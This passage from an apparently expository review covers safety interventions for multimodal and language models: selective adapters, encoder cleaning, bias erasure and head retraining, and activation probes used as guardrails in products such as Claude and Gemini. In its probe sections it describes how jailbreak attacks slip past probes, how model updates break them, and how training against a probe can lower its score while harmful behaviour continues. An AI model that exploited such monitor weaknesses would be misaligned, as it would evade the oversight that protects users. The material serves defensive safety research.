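Selective intervention looks better than the always-on adapter when judged by averages, because it provides most of the safety gain with almost no loss of usefulness. Across four models, the always-on adapter lowered scores on the general tests by 4.6 to 16.2 points, while SafeRI lowered them by at most 1.5.

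On MSSBench, which tests for combined harm, the always-on adapter gained almost 14 points, while SafeRI gained fewer than five. Half of the test's situations are safe and half are unsafe, so a model that helped every time would score 50, and the original model scored only slightly higher. The always-on adapter also beat SafeRI on this test in two of the other three models and tied in the smallest. One likely reason is that SafeRI acts only when it detects signs of danger in the answer, and an answer like "Yes, the left path is a lovely walk" contains none. If the language model never connected the floodwater with the question, the vectors that SafeRI reads may not reveal the danger either.

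The comparison probably makes always-on intervention look worse than it has to be, because the adapter was trained only to correct answers that were already going wrong. SafeRI's advantage also depends on its settings. Keeping the adapter on for 12 tokens instead of eight lowered its safety average to 86.54, no better than the original model. Ma and colleagues chose these settings using benchmarks that also appear in their main results, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

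Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, show that an always-on measure can cost less. SGM dampens individual neurons in the language model's layers, after picture and text have come together. For each neuron, the researchers measure how well its activity separates toxic from non-toxic examples. This score, a, is 0.5 for a neuron that does no better than chance and 1 for one that separates them perfectly. If a is above 0.5, SGM multiplies the neuron's activity by

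λ = 2(1 − a)

A neuron with a score of 0.6 keeps 80 per cent of its activity, and one with a score of 0.9 keeps 20 per cent. The weights stay the same, and a builder can remove the dampening at any time.

SGM reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 45.0 to 4.5 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on a general test fell only from 25.1 to 23.4, and its refusal rate stayed below 1 per cent. A competing method that rewrites the picture as text refused 40.7 per cent of requests.

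Wang and colleagues also tested choosing the neurons to dampen using text alone. The rate of harmful answers was 6 per cent either way, but 161 of 313 answers were shorter than 50 tokens with text alone, compared with 3 when they used pictures and text together. The text-only version kept 78.7 per cent of the model's general score, against 92.9 per cent for SGM. This supports calibrating a safety measure on the combined input even when its target is ordinary toxicity.

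SGM was tested on older models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, mainly for explicitly toxic content. Its harmful rates come from MM-SafetyBench, so the *VLSBench* finding applies to them too. There is no particular reason to expect that dampening neurons that respond to toxicity would improve advice about a flooded path, where neither the request nor the answer is toxic.

### How the encoder still affects safety

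Changing the encoder's output can weaken a language model's refusals even when the picture is irrelevant. LLaVA-1.5 normally takes its picture vectors from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) took them from other layers and paired harmful written requests with harmless photographs. On one set of requests, the model answered harmfully 83.3 per cent of the time with vectors from the first eight layers, 53.5 per cent with the middle eight and 51.2 per cent with the last eight. On another set, the rate fell only from 53.8 per cent with the first eight layers to 48.6 per cent with the last eight.

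Bachu and colleagues argue that the language model had learned to refuse while receiving one kind of vector, and that its refusals carried over poorly to unfamiliar ones, even though the photographs were no more dangerous. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures supports this. It was 74.1 per cent with the encoder's last eight layers and only 24.8 per cent with the first eight. A builder who changes the encoder, or the layer a product reads from, should therefore retest refusals as well as picture recognition. The risk is probably lower with a replacement such as FARE, which keeps its vectors close to the original ones.

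The encoder caused this problem, but the researchers fixed it in the language model. They kept the encoder frozen and trained the language model to respond safely to vectors from the other layers. On the first set of requests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 62.7 to 42.4 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary questions.

An encoder edit can do more when the picture is unsafe by itself. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, trained both of CLIP's encoders to ignore inappropriate content and keep the rest of the scene. If x is an unsafe picture or sentence and c(x) is a cleaned-up version, the new encoder E′ should satisfy

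E′(x) ≈ E′(c(x)) ≈ E(c(x))

where E is the original encoder. The second half of the condition lets existing products use the new encoder without retraining. The training data consisted of 165,000 sets, each with a safe picture, its caption and an unsafe version of both. With the new image encoder in LLaVA, the share of inappropriate descriptions of real nude pictures fell from 62.6 to 26.7 per cent. The new text encoder also made Stable Diffusion produce fewer unsafe pictures, so one training run helped two kinds of product.

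In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found that Safe-CLIP reduced CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on 11 sets of ordinary pictures from 74.3 to 52.2 per cent. Fine-tuning on the safe examples alone reduced it to 67.3 per cent, so about a third of the loss may come from retraining on a narrow dataset. They attribute much of the rest to poor matches between unsafe and safe examples. Their method moves each unsafe example towards the most similar safe one it can find. This raised accuracy to 60.2 per cent and made LLaVA's descriptions slightly safer than Safe-CLIP did.

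This kind of cleaning may make combined harm worse, because it removes evidence that the language model needs. In an example from Yousaf and colleagues, the unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child. Safe-CLIP's data had paired it with a caption about a cake. The new method pairs it with "A kid sitting at a table with some food", which is a closer match and should disturb the encoder less. But if a parent sent such a photograph to an assistant with this encoder and asked whether the room was safe, the assistant might reply that the child was having a meal.

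## Removing bias in a shared encoder or in the task head

Text encoders can also pass on information that a product should not use, such as a person's gender. A recruitment firm might use a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short online biographies. If the classifier recognises male surgeons more reliably than female ones, the firm will overlook some of the women. Researchers measure this gap by comparing the true positive rates for men and women, meaning the share of actual surgeons in each group whom the classifier labels as surgeons. If the classifier finds 90 of 100 male surgeons and 70 of 100 female surgeons, the gap is 20 percentage points.

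Such a classifier is typically a small head on a pretrained encoder, like BERT or RoBERTa, which many other products also use. If the bias comes from the encoder, a supplier could remove it once and make all those products fairer. Their builders would not have to collect data on anyone's gender or race.

### Evidence that debiasing carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea on RoBERTa. They trained the model on one dataset with a penalty for bias, replaced its head with a new one, and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset without further measures against bias. Their six datasets covered hate speech, toxic language, occupations and coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to).

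Hate-speech classifiers often flag harmless sentences only because they mention a group, as in "I am a Muslim". The researchers measured this on 77,000 template sentences by adding up how far each group's false-alarm rate was from the overall rate. Lower scores in the table mean a fairer classifier.

| Preparation of the classifier | Gab posts | Stormfront posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.01 | 11.51 |
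| Earlier training on the other dataset, no debiasing | 14.00 | 8.26 |
| Earlier training on the other dataset, with debiasing | 12.23 | 6.86 |
| Debiasing during the final fine-tuning | 4.20 | 3.80 |

The debiased encoder made the later classifier fairer, but 70 to 77 per cent of the improvement came from the extra training on hate speech, which improved fairness even without debiasing. Debiasing the final classifier directly worked much better.

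That order reversed for tweets in African American English, which toxicity classifiers often flag wrongly. With the debiased encoder, the classifier correctly treated 81.24 per cent of these tweets as harmless, up from 78.77 per cent. Debiasing during the final fine-tuning lowered the share to about 77 per cent. Jin and colleagues also tried to remove several biases from one encoder, but the results were unstable. In one combination, debiasing raised the score on the Gab template test from 12.43 to 21.25.

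### Evidence that fine-tuning data matters more

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on over 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations, and separately on almost 130,000 Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Before fine-tuning on the biographies, they applied SentDebias, which estimates the directions in which gendered words differ and subtracts them from the word embeddings (the vectors the encoder uses to represent individual words).

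SentDebias weakened RoBERTa's association between pronouns and occupations in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". It hardly changed the finished classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even when SentDebias was applied at 50 times the normal strength, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with that of the untreated model. A model trained from random weights also learned much the same bias from the biographies, with a correlation of 0.93.

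A regression analysis suggested that the fine-tuning data affected bias more than the encoder did. A 10 per cent rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in women's true positive rate relative to men's. Reducing the encoder's bias by about as much as SentDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent. However, balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies did not remove the bias, probably because other words in the biographies still indicate gender.

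Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this study with BERT. Balancing the biographies again failed, but deleting the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's embedding space reduced the bias in every occupation. The title goes further than the evidence, because the researchers altered the encoder only by adding random noise or skipping pretraining and did not test a deliberately debiased encoder.

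### Why the results differ

One might expect the debiasing to have failed for Steed and colleagues because fine-tuning overwrote it. But Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole encoder in their main experiments, so this cannot explain the disagreement by itself. They also tested what happens when the debiased encoder stays frozen:

| First dataset → final dataset | Measure | Fine-tuned encoder | Frozen encoder |
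|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront → Gab | Template score (lower is fairer) | 12.23 | 7.82 |
| Gab → Stormfront | Template score (lower is fairer) | 6.86 | 8.24 |
| Two sets of tweets | Harmless tweets judged correctly | 81.24% | 64.80% |

Freezing the encoder reduced bias in one case and increased it in the other two. It also made all three classifiers less accurate at their main task. Jin and colleagues suggest that a classifier with a frozen encoder is less able to learn the new task, so it relies on simple but misleading cues.

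The disagreement more likely arose because the two teams changed different things. SentDebias subtracts directions from the word embeddings and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged. Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder on a task close to the final one, while penalising the bias they would later measure. Steed and colleagues consider their results compatible with Jin and colleagues' results, since both studies show that task training can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

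The choice of measure widens the apparent gap. SentDebias succeeded on a test of pronouns in short template sentences, which is weak evidence of how a classifier will treat whole biographies. Most of the success Jin and colleagues report concerns false alarms about social groups, and their evidence on gender is weaker. A coreference model built on an encoder debiased on biographies had a smaller gender gap than one built on an encoder trained on biographies without debiasing (9.27 against 10.54 points), but the gap was smaller still when they skipped the biographies. A debiased encoder may therefore help with closely related tasks, but each builder would still need to test the finished classifier.

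### What linear erasure guarantees

A supplier can also edit the vectors that the encoder outputs. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, describe a way to change the vectors as little as possible while giving two groups, such as women and men, the same average vector. The edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, P keeps only the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

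If women and men have the same average vector, a linear classifier can't learn to tell them apart. Its average score for a group is the score it gives the group's average vector, so both groups get the same average score. Because the usual training losses are convex, varying the scores around that average can only increase the expected loss. The best linear classifier therefore gives everyone the same score.

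A two-dimensional example shows what remains. Suppose an encoder gives four biographies these vectors:

| | Original vectors | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Women | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (0, 3) and (0, −3) |
| Men | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |

Before the edit, the sign of the first number indicates gender. LEACE sets that number to 0, so both groups average (0, 0), and a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way learns to ignore the vectors. But squaring the second number gives 9 for both women and 1 for both men, so a head that can compute squares separates them perfectly. A hand-set linear rule, "woman if the second number is above 2", also gets three of the four right. LEACE guarantees only that no linear classifier can get a lower convex loss than a constant guess.

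The same thing happens with real encoders. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the vectors of four frozen image encoders, using 85 pairs of facial attributes. On new pictures, linear classifiers predicted the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it, so 0.5 is chance.

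Adversarial training, which TEA uses on image generators, can target nonlinear classifiers too, but its results are easy to misread. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while preventing a small neural network, the adversary, from predicting the author's race. The adversary ended at 49.0 per cent accuracy, about chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design on the same vectors. The new network reached 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on tweets the encoder had not been trained on. Without adversarial training, the figure was 64.5 per cent, so the method had removed some of the information. But an encoder can learn to prevent one adversary from predicting an attribute while a new one still can, so a supplier should test it with newly trained classifiers.

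LEACE also doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier will treat the groups fairly. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that a frozen BERT gave to biographies, which cut the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the occupation head to the edited vectors, its accuracy rose slightly, from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent, but the gap went back up to 0.158, undoing almost two thirds of the improvement. A builder who trains a new head will probably get a result closer to this smaller improvement.

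### When the attribute is linked to the task

One reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for women and men across all occupations, while the true positive rate compares them within one occupation. Suppose 80 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women in a dataset are surgeons, and everyone else is a nurse. A perfect linear score of 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses would average 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, a difference that LEACE does not allow.

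Adding 0.6 to every woman's score would make the averages equal. Female nurses would then score 0.6 and female surgeons 1.6, while male nurses would stay at 0 and male surgeons at 1. The score would reveal gender within each occupation, which it did not before. It would also separate the occupations less well, because female nurses and male surgeons would be only 0.4 apart instead of 1.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the task and the attribute are associated. No edit can then equalise the groups' average vectors both overall and within each task label while keeping a linear signal for the task. They tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, using RAD-DINO, a frozen encoder pretrained on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube. Chest tubes show that a patient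 has had treatment, and they are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung.

They compared LEACE with their own version, TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The table shows AUROC.

| Test | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head detects collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural-network head detects collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
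| Attacker who knows the diagnosis detects chest tube | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE badly damaged the linear diagnostic head, while TC-LEACE gave about the same privacy with a quarter of the damage. Neither hid the tube from a neural-network attacker. An older method that subtracts the overall difference between the groups helped such an attacker, raising its AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited vectors.

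TC-LEACE is the better edit, but it is harder to share because it needs labels for the task as well as the attribute. A supplier would have to fit a new version for each diagnosis. Some reuse may still be possible between similar tasks. *FairSplit* (2026) trains a small projection on top of frozen CLIP and DINOv2 encoders to predict one facial attribute, high cheekbones, fairly. A new linear head on that projection, trained without further labels for the sensitive attribute, then predicted a related attribute more fairly on every measure and kept at least 95 per cent of the ordinary head's average precision. The experiment did not cover unrelated tasks.

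### Retraining only the head

Another approach leaves the information in the vectors and stops the head from relying on it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies classifiers that have learned a shortcut. In one dataset, classifiers must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95 per cent of the training pictures show the bird against its usual background. The classifier learns to use the background, so it does badly on waterbirds photographed on land.

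The encoder had still learned to recognise the birds. When every training picture had the usual background, accuracy on the worst group (the combination of bird and background with the most errors) was 38.4 per cent. The same model scored 94 per cent on pictures of the same kinds of bird against plain grey. The encoder's vectors contained information about both bird and background, but the head gave the background too much weight.

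The repair replaces the head with a new one trained on a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. In this dataset, the background doesn't help predict the bird, so the new head is unlikely to rely on it. The table shows accuracy before and after the repair.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
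| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Social group mentioned | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

These are large gains for a method that changes one layer, and average accuracy fell by at most five points. In all four tests, though, the researchers had first trained the encoder on the task's own biased data. Another of their experiments is closer to the situation of a builder who gets a frozen encoder from a supplier. They took an encoder trained on ImageNet and retrained only the head on pictures with shuffled backgrounds, which also made the classifier rely less on the background.

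The main drawback is that somebody has to label each example in the balanced dataset with both the correct answer and the shortcut attribute. The rarest combination of the two also limits the dataset's size. An occupation classifier with 28 occupations and two genders has 56 groups. If the smallest group contains 50 biographies, the balanced set can hold only 2,800, even if the firm has 400,000.

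Each head serves only one task, so each product also needs its own retraining and balanced dataset. Retraining takes only minutes on one graphics card, but builders with ten classifiers on one encoder would have to collect ten sets of group labels.

A new head also cannot separate information that the encoder has mixed together. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that a single number in the vector often responds to both the object and the shortcut. If a number rises for both feathers and water, the head must either keep using the water or lose some of its evidence about feathers. The paper therefore retrains both the head and the step that combines the encoder's features into one vector.

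### Newer tests, including medical images

Recent work supports head retraining less strongly than the original paper's title suggests. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared head retraining with other repairs on image tasks where data was scarce and the shortcut was also present in the validation data. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better. The missing group labels were hard to generate automatically, and the rare groups had too few examples to choose training settings reliably.

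*SpurCon* (2026) reports higher worst-group accuracy than head retraining on bird pictures, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Its head-retraining baseline used a general image model trained afresh on each dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would do on a frozen medical encoder. The skin-lesion results show why a builder should check accuracy for each group separately. An ordinary linear head on pretrained image vectors had higher average accuracy than SpurCon but zero accuracy on the worst group.

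In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept the medical encoder RAD-DINO frozen and trained three kinds of head on it to detect eight conditions: a linear head, a small neural network and a larger module that combines features from four of the encoder's layers. The larger module was the most accurate on every condition, but it widened the accuracy gaps between racial groups for some conditions and narrowed them for others.

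The researchers also measured how well a classifier could predict race from the features each head used. For the larger module, race was hardest to predict when the module used the encoder's early layers, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the late layers. Yet the early layers produced the largest differences in accuracy between groups. This result comes from one encoder and one dataset, but it suggests that a supplier could make race harder to predict from the vectors without making diagnoses fairer.

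None of these studies retrained a head on group-balanced data over a frozen medical encoder, so that combination has not been tested directly. Enough examples may be hard to find, since only 170 of the 19,237 New Zealand X-rays show a chest tube without a collapsed lung. With that dataset, a hospital that wanted its collapsed-lung detector to stop relying on tubes could train the new head on at most 680 X-rays, 170 from each of the four groups, and would have to set some of those aside for testing.

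## Safety classifiers that read a frozen language model's activations

Chatbot developers also train small heads on frozen models to detect harmful requests and answers. The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard are well-known open examples. A guard model has to process the full text of the finished request or answer from the beginning. A head reuses activations, the internal vectors that the main model has already computed for that text, so it needs far less compute, but it works only with that model.

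### How a linear probe reaches a decision

The simplest head is a linear probe. It takes the activation vector h from a chosen layer, often at the last token of the prompt, and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

which is the same formula that Yang and colleagues applied to router scores.

Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three for simplicity. Suppose a harmful prompt gives h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (0.8, −0.6, 1) and b = −1.5. The sum is 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.2, which σ converts into a probability of 0.77. If the threshold is 0.7, the system blocks the prompt.

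A lower classifier threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose their threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because almost all real prompts are harmless.

### Small heads compared with guard models

The cleanest comparison comes from *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), in which four Apple researchers trained several heads on Qwen2.5-7B. The most elaborate is a side network of 25 million parameters that takes in the main model's activations at every layer. They compared this network with a guard model of the same size and with another as large as the main model. The table shows AUROC.

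| Classifier | Added computation | Hate speech | Unsafe requests | Unsafe answers | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model, 25 million parameters | Under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | Under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Side network, 25 million parameters | Under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Guard model, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

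The side network and the small guard model are the same size, so the difference in their performance comes mostly from the main model's activations. That difference is largest for invented content, which a very small model can hardly detect without those activations. The side network also matches the large guard model, but Krishna and colleagues warn against concluding that it is better. They may not have found the best way to train the large guard, which barely beat the small one at detecting unsafe requests and answers.

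A side network can also selectively switch on an adapter that makes answers safer. In one experiment, this method kept 98 per cent of the model's score on a chat benchmark, while ordinary safety fine-tuning kept 90 per cent. Both reduced harmful answers by the same amount.

In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the activations from a chatbot's last layer. The network scores each token as the chatbot writes it. Scoring a token takes 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 48 milliseconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce it. A product can therefore stop an answer partway through, whereas many guard models can only assess a finished answer.

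The F1 score measures accuracy by combining the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged (100 is perfect). ShieldHead on Gemma-2-9B averaged 79.3 for requests and 84.3 for answers. A version of WildGuard built from the same Gemma model and trained on the same dataset scored 77.1 and 82.9.

ShieldHead lost on some benchmarks. ShieldGemma beat it 82.1 to 76.3 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and 69.4 to 66.5 on ToxicChat, and both WildGuard and GPT-4 beat it on BeaverTails, a set of answers to risky questions. ShieldHead's performance also depends heavily on the main model. On one set of answers, it scored 88.5 with Gemma-2-9B but 76.7 with Llama-3.1-8B.

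The evidence that ShieldHead can locate the harmful part of a text is weaker. Xuan and colleagues labelled the tokens in only 30 conversations, and ShieldHead had an F1 of 84.7 on them. Flagging every token would have scored 78.6, because nearly two thirds of the tokens were labelled unsafe.

The classifier in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a prompt's activation vector at each layer lies from the average vector for safe prompts and from the average for harmful ones. It divides the difference in each direction by the typical spread of prompts in that direction, so differences count for less where prompts vary a lot. A gap of 2 counts as 0.5 if the spread is 4, while a gap of 1 counts as 5 if the spread is 0.2. The classifier then combines the results from the most informative layers.

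With OLMo2-7B as the main model, the classifier's average F1 on eight sets of prompts was 90.2, against 88.9 for WildGuard. With Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 models of similar size, it scored between 86.0 and 88.3, below WildGuard but above the other four guard models in the test. It adds less than 0.001 per cent to the computation needed to process a prompt, and about 1,000 training examples are enough for competitive results. Refusing the prompts it flagged cut Mistral-7B's rate of harmful answers from 78.3 to 15.9 per cent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9 to 6.2 per cent.

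Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) report much larger advantages over guard models in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. Their linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B had an F1 of 99.0 on prompts about finance, compared with 87.5 for the best guard model, Granite Guardian. On prompts about the European Union's AI Act, the scores were 92.6 and 63.3. But they trained a new probe for each domain on 500 examples from the same benchmark, and used the guard models as published. Guard models fine-tuned on those 500 examples would have been a fairer baseline. The results still show that a builder with a few hundred labelled examples can fit a probe to its own rules.

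The probes did worst on implicit hate speech, with an F1 of 74.4, although the best guard model scored only 66.8. Ermellino and colleagues also argue that the direction their probe uses controls how the model represents safety. To test this, they shifted activations along that direction and passed them back to the same probe, and its classification changed. The probe's score depends on that direction by construction, so this result is little evidence about the model.

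### Probes in Claude and Gemini

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used separate models to check requests and answers and added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the chatbot. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, aiming to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with less compute.

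The probe has to score an answer while Claude is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If an answer turns harmful halfway through, ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the harmless beginning as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score before σ. In a two-token answer with scores of −4 and 3, the second token would get 99.9 per cent of the weight. They also average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token cannot block an answer.

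In about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, about 1.4 per cent of attacks got past the probe. It nearly matched a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, with almost no extra computation. A probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small, 4-billion-parameter guard model. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard model did.

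The final system uses both. The probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5 per cent of them to the Haiku-based guard. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_guard

If the probe gives 2 and the guard gives −3, the final score is −0.25, so a strongly negative guard score can outweigh a positive probe score. The next table compares four systems that Anthropic tested. A serious weakness is that one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

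| System | Computation (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

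The saving in computation is clear, but the last three systems had one, two and five weaknesses, which are too few to rank their safety reliably. Combining a probe with a guard model still makes sense. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores from this pair agreed less closely than those from two guard models, so each is more likely to catch what the other misses.

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of attacks in very long prompts. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that score 8, and all the others score −2. The average is −1.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Their preferred probe uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, which in this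 example is 8. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks, even though they trained it only on short prompts.

The probe's overall error, weighted to penalise false alarms, was 2.64 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had an error of 2.04 per cent at more than 10,000 times the cost. When the probe passed only its uncertain cases, about 8 per cent of prompts, to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error are wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

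### When the main model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and fine-tuning the model can change those activations. Suppose the builder in the earlier example fine-tunes its chatbot, and the same harmful prompt now gives the vector (1.6, −0.7, 0.2). The sum becomes 1.28 + 0.42 + 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.4, and the probability falls from 0.77 to 0.60. The threshold is still 0.7, so the chatbot no longer blocks the prompt.

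Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models for four tasks, froze the probes, and retested them after routine model updates to measure how often their performance degraded. In the table, a large drop means a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and an unusable probe is one whose AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update to the main model | Tests with a large drop | Probe unusable |
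|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights or activations with fewer bits) | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter on a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

A builder can therefore compress a model with little risk to its probes, but fine-tuning it carries more risk. Some probes are also far more fragile than others. Those that detect personal information had a large drop in performance in 57 per cent of tests, compared with 36 per cent for those that detect harmful requests and 8 per cent for those that separate unsafe requests from similar but safe ones.

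AUROC can understate the damage from an update. The median AUROC of the harmful-request probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests they caught fell by 10 percentage points when false alarms were held at 1 per cent. That second figure applies only if somebody resets the threshold after the update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is about probes that fail at the threshold their builder chose before the update.

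The information a probe reads usually survives fine-tuning. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had mainly moved the information to a different direction. In a follow-up test, realigning the updated model's activations with the original's was enough in all 111 cases that needed repair, and this takes no labelled examples. However, the builder has to know that the probe needs this repair, and a supplier that publishes a model with a probe cannot do it for everyone who later fine-tunes the model.

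Probes can keep working after larger changes to a model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), harmful-request probes trained on four base models transferred without changes to later versions of the same models, including reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Since fine-tuning often broke similar probes in Duan's tests, a builder should retest after each update instead of relying on either result.

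Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder, because the two models' activations may not have the same length. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tests ways to do this with ordinary unlabelled text, for firms that have lost the original training data or never had it because it belongs to a vendor. The simplest "mean-shift" probes, which have no settings to tune, transferred best. Matching the two models' activations more closely did not necessarily make the probes work better.

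Developers can also make a probe unreliable by using its score as a training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score may then fall while the harmful behaviour continues. The paper also tests probes that keep learning as the model changes.

### Fitting the main model to its guard

A guard model avoids most of these problems because it receives only text. One copy can serve several chatbots built on different models, and replacing one of those models doesn't change the guard's input format. The builder should probably still retest the guard, since a new model may phrase harmful answers in ways that were rare in the guard's training data. The guard also has less information because, as Duan notes, it cannot use anything the main model computes before writing.

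It is also possible to adapt the main model to its guard. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, start from the fact that guards make most of their mistakes on borderline answers. Let t be the guard's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe, and u the answer's usefulness. If the guard blocks answers with t of 0.5 or more, and wrongly blocking a safe answer costs as much as showing an unsafe one, the expected value of an answer is

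- u − t if the user sees it
- −(1 − t) if the guard blocks it.

For u = 1, an answer's value is 0.95 at t = 0.05 and 0.55 at t = 0.45. Just over the threshold, at t = 0.55, the value drops to −0.45. It rises to −0.05 at t = 0.95, because blocking is probably correct there.

Ball and Haupt therefore fine-tuned four models to write useful answers that their guard, Llama Guard 2, could classify with confidence. GPT-4.1 then rated the answers. Harmfulness fell for every model; for Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.19 to 0.04. Average helpfulness rose slightly for three models and fell slightly for the largest. When they left usefulness out of the training reward, the smallest model began to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness rating dropped from 2.13 to 1.40. The three larger models did not have this problem.

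The reward in the main experiment is u + t for blocked answers and u − t for the rest, so an answer that the guard is certain to block earns one point more than an equally useful answer that it is certain to allow. This could teach a model to depend on its guard. Ball and Haupt tested every model with the guard attached, so their results don't show how safe the models would be without it.

### Who can remove the check

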